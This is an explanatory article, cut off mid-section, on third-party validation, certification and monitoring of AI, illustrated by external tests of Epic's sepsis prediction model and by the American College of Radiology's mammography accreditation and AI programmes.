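# Independent validation, certification and monitoring of AI, and their role in public trust

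## What independent checking of AI means

Independent checking of AI is the testing, certification and monitoring of AI systems by organisations that neither make nor buy them. Professional associations, accreditors, auditors and testing laboratories do this work, some because a law requires it and others because a manufacturer or a hospital pays them. The schemes are most developed in medicine and newer for hiring software and the largest AI models. Supporters expect these checks to add to government oversight, and a few want them to replace it. They also expect the checks to increase public trust in AI, which is beneficial only if the systems deserve that trust.

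### Why a seller's own claims are weak evidence

A hospital choosing software to read X-rays cannot see how good the software is. Every vendor claims high accuracy, and a careless vendor can print the same figure as a careful one. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, George Akerlof (1970) worked out what happens when buyers of used cars can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) gave him a share of that year's economics prize for this research.

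In the model, the quality x of the cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values the same car at 1.5x, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers see only the price, p. Only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer who pays p therefore expects a car worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price whatever p is, so nobody trades. Trade resumes if both sides are equally ignorant of each car's quality, so the market fails because sellers know more than buyers.

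AI products sell, so their market has not fully collapsed. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues for a milder form of this failure, in which buyers discount all claims equally and a firm that spends heavily on safety cannot charge more for it. Voluntary disclosure only partly helps. A firm that documents its system's weaknesses gives material to competitors and to anyone who wants to sue, while a rival that discloses nothing avoids this risk. Outsiders also cannot verify the document. The paper advocates certification and has little direct evidence on AI buyers. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73 percent thought responsible AI practices made financial success more likely and 14 percent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

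Unlike the owner of a used car, who knows its faults, the maker of an AI system may not know how it will perform in a hospital with different scanners and patients. An outside checker then has to produce information that nobody yet has.

Akerlof's remedies included guarantees, which move the risk to the seller, brand names, which give disappointed customers a way to punish the seller, and licences and diplomas, which certify skill. He warned that the certifying body must itself be credible and that private institutions of this kind tend towards "concentrations of power". Experience in other markets is encouraging, with reservations. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which posted hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to the better ones. Public report cards in health care also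 changed behaviour, but some providers responded by selecting their patients.

### The parties and the terms

The British standards body BSI sorts checks by who performs them. The maker is the first party, the buyer or user is the second, and a body that is neither is the third. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) complains that people use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. Bogen also treats independence as a matter of degree. A third party is not very independent if it examines only what the developer chooses to show it.

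To see how the terms fit together, suppose a company builds a tool that marks chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads those first. The company trains the tool on images from three hospitals and tests it on other images from the same three.

Validation means testing whether a system performs well enough for its intended use, on data not used to develop it. For example, a university laboratory might test a company's X-ray tool on 1,000 images from hospitals whose data the company never used, and compare the tool's marks with expert readings. The images come from new hospitals because a model can learn the quirks of particular scanners, and a test on images from the same scanners would not reveal this.

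Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a stated standard. A certifier could certify that the tool catches at least 85 percent of collapsed lungs, or it could certify the company's management procedures or a hospital's arrangements for using AI. A patient could not tell which from the word "certified" alone.

Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is competent to do a job. Often that job is certification, so the accreditor examines the certifier and the certifier examines the AI tool. In US health care, accreditation usually means that a private accreditor has inspected a hospital and recognised it as fit to treat patients.

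An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a report. A year after a hospital installs an AI tool, an auditor might check the hospital's records to see whether staff received training and whether anyone logged the cases the tool missed.

Post-deployment monitoring means continuing to measure a system's performance in ordinary use. Each month the hospital compares the tool's marks with the radiologists' final reports and calculates the concordance, the rate at which they agree. If concordance falls from 94 to 88 percent after the hospital replaces its scanners, that is drift, a change in performance over time because inputs, users or surroundings have changed. One hospital may struggle to tell a local fault from a fault in the product. A registry, a shared database to which many sites send standard records, lets it compare its results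 with those of other sites. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that most AI assurance still stops at release, while aviation has mandatory incident reporting and regulators track the side effects of drugs for as long as they are on sale.

### Reading the test results

Suppose 50 of the laboratory's 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and the results are as follows.

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
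|---|---|---|---|
| Tool marks the X-ray | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Tool leaves it unmarked | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags: 45 of 50, or 90 percent. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged: 855 of 950, also 90 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, and here it is 45 of 140, or 32 percent. Two alerts in three are false alarms, from a tool that its maker could truthfully advertise as 90 percent accurate. (A program that never marked anything would be 95 percent accurate on these images, and useless.)

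Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. In a clinic where only 10 in 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, the same sensitivity and specificity give 9 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so the predictive value drops to about 8 percent. A figure from one site may therefore mislead staff at another, even when the tool behaves identically at both.

### Trust and trustworthiness

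An AI system is trustworthy if it works as well as people need it to, whether or not the people who rely on it trust it. A certificate could raise trust without improving the system, which is one reason researchers run experiments on seals and labels. The sensible aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how trustworthy the system is.

Erlei and colleagues tested how well people judge when to rely on AI. They gave 330 participants 30 paid decisions each, on whether a skin mark was cancerous, a loan application was sound or a hotel review was genuine. Participants could decide alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. When participants had no information about the systems' quality, they used them too little if three of the ten were bad and too much if nine were.

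Other participants saw an accuracy score for each system. All the good systems scored high, but so did a third of the bad ones. The scores changed which systems people picked, but not how often they delegated. When three or six of the systems were bad, these different choices led to about one extra correct answer in ten. When nine were bad, the researchers found no reliable gain, probably because only one in four of the high-scoring systems was good. Another group facing nine bad systems could see exactly which system was good, but still delegated only 58 percent of its decisions.

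So accurate information improved people's choices but did not calibrate their trust. The experiment was also designed so that the scores were accurate. In a real market, someone has to ensure that scores are accurate, and third parties offer to do this.

### What the public thinks of companies and regulators

*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, found that 59 percent of US adults had "not too much" or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among AI experts the share was 55 percent overall, 39 percent for those at private companies and 60 percent for those at universities. Similar shares lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, at 62 percent of the public and 53 percent of the experts. Pew surveyed more than 5,400 adults and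 over 1,000 experts in 2024, according to *Americans and AI Experts Split on Artificial Intelligence's Future, Pew Study Finds* (Werner, 2025).

Pew repeated the questions in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that distrust of companies was unchanged at 59 percent, while distrust of the government had risen to 67 percent. The share of Democrats without confidence in government regulation rose from 54 to 74 percent, but the Republican share fell from 70 to 61 percent. Confidence in the regulator seems to depend a good deal on who is in office, which is some argument for checkers who do not change with elections.

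These numbers vary considerably with the wording of the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Fathom (2025), an organisation that promotes private verification of AI, found in 2,036 interviews that 50 percent trusted technology companies on AI governance and 35 percent trusted the federal government.

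People trust independent experts more than government or AI companies to oversee AI. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents picked the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry were chosen by 48 percent, a new federal agency by 33 percent and AI companies by 21 percent. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 72 percent of US adults wanted independent experts to run safety tests before release, compared with 48 percent for the government and 37 percent for each company. Majorities in other countries also support independent testing. In a 2023 survey of nine countries for the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the share of people who agreed that independent experts should test powerful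 AI ranged from 59 percent in Japan to 76 percent in Britain and Singapore.

Respondents were judging the idea of "independent experts", with no organisation named and no mention of who would pay, so their answers don't show confidence in any existing checker. People also seem to want government oversight as well as independent review. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 US adults, found that 89 percent favoured third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 percent favoured letting the federal government block a system found to pose a risk.

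### Four relations to government

Some private checks are voluntary, such as LEED, a green-building certificate that builders can seek from a US non-profit. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, offers LEED and ENERGY STAR as models for AI in *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024). ENERGY STAR, a label for efficient appliances, is also voluntary, but two federal departments run it. The weakness of any voluntary scheme is that firms expecting to fail can choose not to apply.

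In other cases a government accepts a private check in place of its own. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, treats a hospital as meeting most of the programme's conditions if an approved private accreditor has passed it. This arrangement is called deemed status, and it means that when an accreditor wrongly passes a hospital, the government does too.

A law may also require a check and leave private bodies to carry it out. The European Union relies on notified bodies, usually private organisations, which member states designate to assess products before sale. New York City requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get an outside audit.

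Private checks are most contentious when they are offered instead of law, as a reason for legislators not to act or for a regulator to give up a review it already performs. If the private check then fails, the courts may be the only safeguard left. NTIA raised a milder option, in which certification could give a firm some protection from lawsuits if legislation allowed it. The agency also relayed a warning that private certifiers struggle to gain legitimacy.

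### Five questions for any scheme

Since "independent" and "certified" describe strong and weak checks alike, it helps to ask the same five questions of each scheme.

1. What does the check cover? It may be the model alone, the product in use, the firm's procedures or the results for patients. A firm can follow every recommended procedure and still sell a tool that helps nobody.
2. Who pays? A maker that chooses and pays its own checker can take its business to a more lenient one.
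3. What can the checker see? A checker with the raw data and free choice of tests can find faults that the maker missed or hid. One who reads only a summary from the maker mostly confirms the summary.
4. What does the checker publish? Bogen counts control over disclosure, along with control over which systems and questions are in scope, among the marks of how independent an assessment is. A bare pass tells a buyer much less than the sensitivity, the test population and the version of the software.
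5. What follows a failure? The maker may have to fix the tool or withdraw it, or may simply lose a logo. In some schemes nothing happens at all, and the hospital goes on using the tool.

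## An outside test of the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals, and early antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances. Many hospitals therefore run software that scans patients' records for early signs. One of the most widely used tools comes from Epic Systems. The company's electronic record system serves 56 percent of US hospitals and health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

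### How the tool spread

Epic built the tool with data on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and released it in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the software takes a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and other details from the record, gives each a fixed weight and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, staff get an alert.

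A hospital that already had Epic's record system had little to install to use the sepsis model. KLAS Research, which surveys hospitals about their software, reported in 2020 that sepsis prediction was among the most common uses of Epic's AI models. One hospital executive wanted as much analysis as possible in a single system so that doctors would not have to log in to others. Buyers relied heavily on Epic's own performance figures. In 2019, CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* quoted an Epic report in which 16 percent of alerts were correct at a threshold of 4 and 50 percent at 40.

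No regulator had reviewed the tool either. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices in the United States, but in 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, provided they can examine the basis for the advice. Hospitals adopted sepsis scores as decision support of this kind. It is debatable whether a doctor can examine the basis of a proprietary score, and in its 2022 guidance the FDA classed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device. By then hundreds of hospitals had Epic's tool. The FDA first authorised an AI diagnostic tool for sepsis in April 2024, and it was made by another company.

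### The Michigan study

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan, an Epic customer, published the first large independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. It was an external validation, meaning a test on patients from outside the hospitals that supplied the development data. They took the scores that Epic's software had calculated for 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, and compared them with what happened to the patients.

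The test required a rule for deciding who had sepsis. A hospitalisation counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the patient had a sepsis diagnosis code and, within six hours, two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ failure. By this rule, 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7 percent, involved sepsis.

The study's main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Coin tossing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

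They then looked at alerts at a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. The software flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18 percent, and missed 1,709 sepsis cases. The other counts follow by subtraction.

| | All hospitalisations | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, alert | 843 | 22 |
| Sepsis, no alert | 1,709 | 44 |
| No sepsis, alert | 6,128 | 159 |
| No sepsis, no alert | 29,775 | 774 |

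(The last column is one short because of rounding.) Sensitivity was therefore 33 percent and positive predictive value 12 percent. Per 1,000 hospitalisations, the tool caught 22 cases of sepsis, missed 44 and raised 159 false alerts.

Even the figure of 22 overstates how useful the tool was, because doctors were already treating most of those patients. Only 183 of the patients it caught, about 5 per 1,000 hospitalisations, had not received antibiotics promptly. That is 38 alerts for each patient who might have been treated sooner because of one.

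### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study in a statement reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one. It said that every hospital had to tune the tool before using it and that customers had "complete transparency" into the model. Epic also said that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

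The argument about thresholds is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed more than 44 of the 66 cases. The AUC is calculated across all thresholds, so changing the threshold would not have improved the poor result of 0.63. EHRIntelligence described a 2023 study in which higher thresholds also reduced false alarms but led to too many missed cases and later warnings. The 183 patients are a better argument, though nobody knows how many of them an alert would have helped.

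In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the disagreement to how sepsis was defined and timed, not to an error in Epic's analysis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when clinicians intervened. A model developed this way learns to find sepsis that doctors already recognise.

### Why results differ between hospitals

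The model's measured accuracy depends heavily on when its scores are taken. For *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) went back to Michigan's records and calculated the model's accuracy across 77,582 hospitalisations three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
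|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors began tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's inputs included antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor had already suspected sepsis and prescribed them. Counting that score in a study would mean crediting the software with the doctor's suspicion, a problem researchers call label leakage. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The last row probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, since an earlier cut-off also leaves the model less data. Even so, an AUC of 0.47 is no evidence that the tool could detect sepsis before doctors did.

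The model's performance also varies with a hospital's case mix, the kinds of patients it treats. A study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A likely reason is that very ill patients have abnormal readings whether or not they have sepsis, so the scores of those with and without it overlap.

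In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of the tool within one Massachusetts health system and saw the same pattern. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. When each hospital visit was counted once, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Two thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, who were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. A study that includes such patients will report a higher AUC than one limited to inpatients, even if the software is identical.

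Finally, doctors have no single agreed test for sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 visits. Sepsis-3, which researchers commonly use, gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89. A definition based on Medicare's quality measure gave 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94, and the CDC's gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85. Despite the higher AUC, only 7 percent of alerts were correct under the Medicare definition, compared with 11 percent under Sepsis-3, because there were fewer cases to find. Results for the original model varied even more between studies. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and colleagues that used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, within the range that Epic had claimed.

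### The second version

Epic released a redesigned model in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic built it around the Sepsis-3 definition, and each hospital can retrain it on data from its own past patients. These changes address two of the criticisms, though the model still uses medicines as inputs.

Hospitals again adopted the second version of the model before anyone had published an independent test across several health systems. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. In February 2026, Wong, Currey and colleagues published a multi-site test, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covering 227,091 encounters at four health systems. All four had retrained the second version locally and were using it for live alerts, while the old version ran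 in the background without sending alerts.

The new version was better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the tool caught 60 percent of cases. At those thresholds, 13 to 26 percent of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old version. The new version's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they discarded scores from after the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues mostly agree, although in their data the AUC dropped to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

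False alerts remain the main problem. In Michigan, 41 of every 1,000 encounters involved sepsis. The new version caught 25 of these and missed 16, and it produced about 163 false alerts. That is close to the number in the 2021 study, although differences in patients and definitions make the comparison rough. At MetroHealth, a Cleveland system that serves many poorer patients, the new version had the same sensitivity with only about 40 false alerts per 1,000 encounters.

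These figures also exclude some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that period. In Michigan this removed 30 percent of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the tool's sensitivity there from 60 to 42 percent. However, many of these patients may have been so ill on arrival that staff needed no warning.

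Dutta and colleagues also found many false alerts when they tested the new version silently, with its scores hidden from clinicians. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the tool caught 82 percent of Sepsis-3 cases but flagged 21 percent of all visits, and 89 percent of those alerts were false. No more than half the alerts were correct at any threshold.

Epic now cites the four-site study in its own defence. In 2026, a spokesperson responded to a review that pooled studies of Epic's prediction tools. The spokesperson told the journalist Vaidya that most of the studies covered first-generation models, and that Epic already advises customers to validate its tools locally. But more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

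### What one hospital's test can settle

Michigan was a buyer testing its supplier's product, which makes it a second party rather than a third party. Unlike many outside auditors, it had the raw scores and full patient records, and it was free to choose the definition of sepsis and publish the result. But it could not make Epic fix the model or make other hospitals stop using it.

A hospital can use a local test to learn whether a tool works on its own patients and where to set the threshold. In the four-system study, the score needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss most of its cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. For the same reason, a good result at one hospital is weak evidence that the tool will work at another.

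Accuracy is also harder to measure once the alerts are live. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 those orders help determine who counts as a case, so the alerts can make the tool look more accurate than it is. A patient whom nobody treats for infection never counts as a case, so some of the tool's misses go uncounted. Silent testing avoids the first problem but not the second. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently because their hospitals depended on the alerts.

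Accuracy also does not establish that patients benefit. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that this model improved outcomes. In that study, Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44 percent lower after their alerts went live. However, they compared patients before and after the change. Staff who are looking harder for sepsis will diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment is no better.

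Many hospitals install such tools without testing them, and few have research staff like Michigan's. In their 2021 study, the Michigan researchers urged professional organisations that write national guidelines to make formal recommendations about these models. The main US radiologists' association has gone further by offering validation as a central service and pooling results from many sites.

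## How the American College of Radiology checks products and hospitals

The American College of Radiology is the main professional association of US radiologists, with more than 40,000 members. It assessed X-ray departments long before it became interested in AI. Its record in mammography, the X-ray examination of breasts for cancer, is a useful guide to what its checks can achieve.

### Mammography accreditation

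In 1985 a survey by the FDA and state radiation officials found that image quality and radiation dose varied widely among US mammography facilities. The American Cancer Society asked the College to act, and in 1987 the College began accrediting facilities that applied. According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005), only 7,246 of about 11,000 facilities had applied by 1992, many of them because they knew a law was coming. Of the applicants, 4,662 had full accreditation. The College did not inspect facilities in person, so a substandard one might still pass.

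Congress passed the Mammography Quality Standards Act in 1992. Since October 1994, a facility has needed both accreditation and a certificate to perform mammography legally. The Department of Veterans Affairs runs a similar system. The FDA took most of its first rules under the act from the College's voluntary standards.

| Step | Who does it | How often | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | The College, or a state body that the FDA has approved | Every 3 years | Sample images, equipment tests, staff qualifications |
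| Certification | The FDA, or one of a few states | Every 3 years | That the facility has accreditation |
| Inspection | Mostly state inspectors under contract to the FDA | Every year | Radiation dose, a test image, staff and quality-control records |

Facilities pay for their own inspections, which in 2003 cost $1,749 for the first machine. The FDA can suspend a certificate, fine a facility up to $10,000 per examination or make it warn its patients. The agency also evaluates every accreditor each year. In its review of 2018, the FDA found that one of the four accreditors had visited too few facilities.

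In 2023 the College reviewed 30 cases from Farmbrook Radiology in Michigan and found that 13 did not meet its standards for image quality. It revoked the practice's accreditation within days, the trade site Radiology Business reported, and the federal certificate lapsed the same month. The FDA then made Farmbrook notify patients and referring doctors about two years of examinations.

Image quality improved under this system. Inspectors X-ray a plastic block containing 16 objects that imitate fibres, specks of calcium and tumours, and a facility passes if at least four fibres, three groups of specks and three tumours are visible. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in *Mammography Services* (1997) that 89 percent of facilities produced an acceptable image in 1992 and 98 percent from 1995 onwards. Scores were already rising under the voluntary programme, so the law does not explain all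 of the improvement. The accreditation results are more direct evidence. In the first ten months, 35 percent of the machines submitted to the College failed at the first attempt, and almost all of them passed after their owners made improvements. According to the College's *Passing Results*, the share passing first time rose from 70 percent in 1994 to 94 percent in 2012.

It is much less clear whether radiologists read the images any better. GAO could not tell, and eight years later the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council could not either. Studies had found that radiologists often disagreed about the same mammogram. Some experts wanted to test radiologists' skill, but the FDA thought this too difficult and costly, and left facilities to track their own results. The system therefore checks image quality thoroughly but does little to check diagnoses. An AI scheme could likewise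 examine equipment and procedures closely but do little to check whether the AI's answers are right.

### What became of Certify-AI

The College founded its Data Science Institute in 2017 to work on AI. In the institute's first programme, Define-AI, radiologists defined tasks for which software would be useful. The planned next step was Certify-AI, in which the College would test developers' products against a common standard before hospitals used them. An early account in the trade magazine 24x7 listed a standard route for "algorithm validation and certification" among the institute's aims. The institute hoped this would protect patients and speed up FDA review.

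The American College of Radiology seems to have let its plan for Certify-AI lapse. It left Certify-AI out when it described the institute's initiatives to the FDA in December 2025, and again when it published an account of its AI products from Define-AI onwards in July 2026. A likely reason is that there were too many models to test them all, as Bibb Allen, then the institute's chief medical officer, said in Health Imaging's *Concerns raised over how hospitals can validate radiology AI algorithms*. He pointed hospitals instead to the College's catalogue of products and to AI-LAB, software they could use to run tests themselves.

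The American College of Radiology offers AI developers testing, expert labelling of images and help with FDA applications, but developers who use these services are its clients. The College also helped to found the Healthcare AI Challenge, in which radiologists use images the developers have not seen to grade AI systems that draft whole reports. Neither provides a certificate that a hospital could look up before buying a product.

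### How a central validation service works

To test the tool that marks X-rays showing a collapsed lung, a central service would first specify the use, such as putting adults' chest X-rays with a collapsed lung at the top of the reading list. A tool that does this well may be no good at measuring the size of the collapse or at reading children's X-rays.

The service then collects images from many hospitals and keeps them hidden from the developer. If the developer could see them, or could keep submitting versions until one passed, the score would partly measure how well the developer had learned the test. Radiologists label each image without seeing the tool's answer. Usually several radiologists label the same image, and there is a rule for settling disagreements. Where possible they use better evidence, such as a CT scan from the same day, because a small collapse may not be visible on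 an X-ray. The developer submits a locked version of the software, and the result applies only to that version.

The number of images depends on what the service wants to prove. Suppose the tool's true sensitivity is 0.95 and the service wants to show that it exceeds 0.90. It accepts a 5 percent chance of passing a tool whose sensitivity is only 0.90, and it wants an 80 percent chance of passing this one. These choices correspond to the values 1.645 and 0.84 on the normal curve, and the number of X-rays with a collapsed lung is approximately

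n = (1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05))² / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 183.1

or 184 after rounding up. The tool passes if it catches at least 173 of them.

If 1 X-ray in 100 shows a collapsed lung, a service that took images as they came would need 18,400 of them to find 184 positive cases, so services seek out positive cases instead. This does not bias sensitivity, but it inflates the positive predictive value, which each hospital must recalculate for its own patients. To show the same thing separately for three makes of scanner, a service needs 184 positive cases from each, or 552 in all.

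Tests for FDA clearance can be small. BriefCase, a tool that flags suspected collapsed lungs, was tested on 619 X-rays, of which 139 were positive, according to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from a society of regulatory specialists. Sensitivity was 94.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 89.9 to 97.8, so the test could not quite rule out a true sensitivity of 90 percent. It could not have shown much about subgroups of patients either. *RAISE* (2023), a paper on AI safety in radiology, describes clearance studies as often limited in scale and diversity. It names medical societies among the bodies that could run independent tests, and suggests pooling small studies to get firmer results.

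At the end, the service publishes a report that lists the software version, the source of the images, the counts behind each percentage and the results for each subgroup. The subgroup results matter because a tool can do well overall but badly on images from portable scanners.

*Establishing a validation infrastructure for imaging-based artificial intelligence algorithms before clinical implementation* (2024) identifies three major practical obstacles: hospitals must protect patients' data, developers guard their software, and each model has its own technical requirements. Testers must also repeat the work for each new version and each new use. Allen's objection to testing every product is therefore reasonable, but the College could still test the most widely used ones.

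### ARCH-AI

In June 2024 the College began to recognise hospitals and radiology practices for the way they manage AI. The scheme's full name is the ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI, or ARCH-AI. The American College of Radiology's *Site Attestation Information* contains the criteria. A site must:

- have a group that oversees AI, with at least a clinical lead and a technical lead
- keep an inventory of the models in use and involve cybersecurity or compliance staff before a new one goes live
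- record what each model is for and which examinations it processes
- have local experts assess each model on local data, and train its users
- monitor performance over time and register for Assess-AI, the College's registry of AI results.

The site, as the buyer, vouches for itself by attesting that it does these things, and the College adds its name. The criteria include no minimum accuracy, no inspection and no penalty. A site must have "a mechanism to monitor" its models, but a hospital that found poor results and did nothing would still meet this requirement. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) described the criteria as "intentionally not prescriptive", so that organisations could adapt them. (Two of the three work for the College and the third is one of its volunteer leaders.) Flexibility makes sense in a new field where a rural practice and a university hospital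 have very different resources, but it also means that two recognised sites may have little in common.

Sites get a badge to display in waiting rooms. Imaging Technology News' *ARCH-AI Can Help Radiology Sites Safely and Effectively Implement AI* (2024) reported that the College hoped the badge would show patients, insurers and referring doctors that a site was committed to safe AI. A patient might reasonably think the badge means that someone has tested the AI.

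Only 29 organisations have joined, including one abroad, the University Hospital of Bern, according to the American College of Radiology's *Impact Report 2025*. Yet nearly 90 percent of the members who answered a College survey use AI in some form, according to Tessa Cook, who chairs its informatics commission. An earlier list of 20 recognised organisations on the College's *ARCH AI* page included the Mayo Clinic, the Cleveland Clinic, Yale and Penn. These institutions probably had AI committees already, so recognition may have changed little there. Cost is unlikely to be the main barrier, since the College calls the scheme low-cost and includes the first year of the registry free. More likely, few have joined because no law or insurer requires it. Mammography accreditation was also voluntary before 1992, though it attracted far more applicants.

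### The 2026 practice parameter and planned accreditation

The College intends to replace ARCH-AI with full accreditation. Its procedure first requires a practice parameter, a formal statement of how radiologists should do something. The College and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine wrote one for AI, and the College's Council approved it at the annual meeting in May 2026.

The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* covers the same topics as ARCH-AI in more detail. Under it, practices should agree on acceptable performance before they test a product, so that they cannot adjust the standard to fit the result. They should test on local images from a range of scanners, log how often doctors override the software, and decide in advance who has the authority to switch it off. A doctor who asks for a product should not take part in deciding whether to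 adopt it. Models that the FDA does not regulate, including many that generate text, need additional oversight.

None of this is binding. Like the College's other parameters, this one is described in its preamble as an educational tool that does not set a legal standard of care, though courts have sometimes found such documents useful as evidence. Practices and their doctors also have a reason to follow the parameter, because it leaves them responsible for patients' care when they use AI.

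Small hospitals will find local testing the hardest part. The College told the FDA that some institutions spend three to six months on it. They run the software on cases with known answers, then try it on a limited number of current patients before releasing it to everyone. If a hospital sees 20 collapsed lungs in that time and its tool catches 18, the measured sensitivity is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 percent. A test this small can reveal a faulty installation or a very bad product, but it cannot distinguish a good product from a mediocre one. A central service like Certify-AI could have made that distinction for hospitals of every size.

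The College set out its plans for accreditation in *The Road Map for ACR Practice Accreditation for Radiology Artificial Intelligence* by Larson, Bhargavan-Chatfield and colleagues (2025). They hoped to start it in about 2027, as Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* reported, and to retire ARCH-AI once it was running. In 2026 the Council approved work on the scheme, and a committee is now developing it. In the College's other programmes, expert reviewers examine a facility's images and records. If they examined hospitals' AI test results in the same way, accreditation would, unlike ARCH-AI, be a real third-party check.

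### AI Central and Transparent-AI

Since 2018, the College has run AI Central, a free online directory that helps buyers compare FDA-cleared imaging AI products. It recently added a calculator that estimates a product's errors based on how common the disease is among a hospital's patients. The estimate depends on accurate figures for the product's sensitivity and specificity, which can differ from site to site.

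The FDA's public summaries often lack details that buyers want. In late 2023 the College therefore started Transparent-AI, which invites manufacturers to disclose more, such as the demographics of the patients in their training data and the scanners that produced the images. A hospital with many elderly patients can then check whether a product was trained on data from similar patients. Participation is free and voluntary, and manufacturers that take part get a badge on their AI Central listing.

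A mediocre product with full documentation can earn the badge, because the College awards it for disclosure rather than performance. Readers may not notice the difference between the two. Radiology Business's coverage of the launch described AI Central as a place to find algorithms "vetted for performance", although the FDA, not the College, had done the vetting. Makers with something to hide can also choose not to take part, though a missing badge gives buyers a reason to ask questions.

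### The College's own interests

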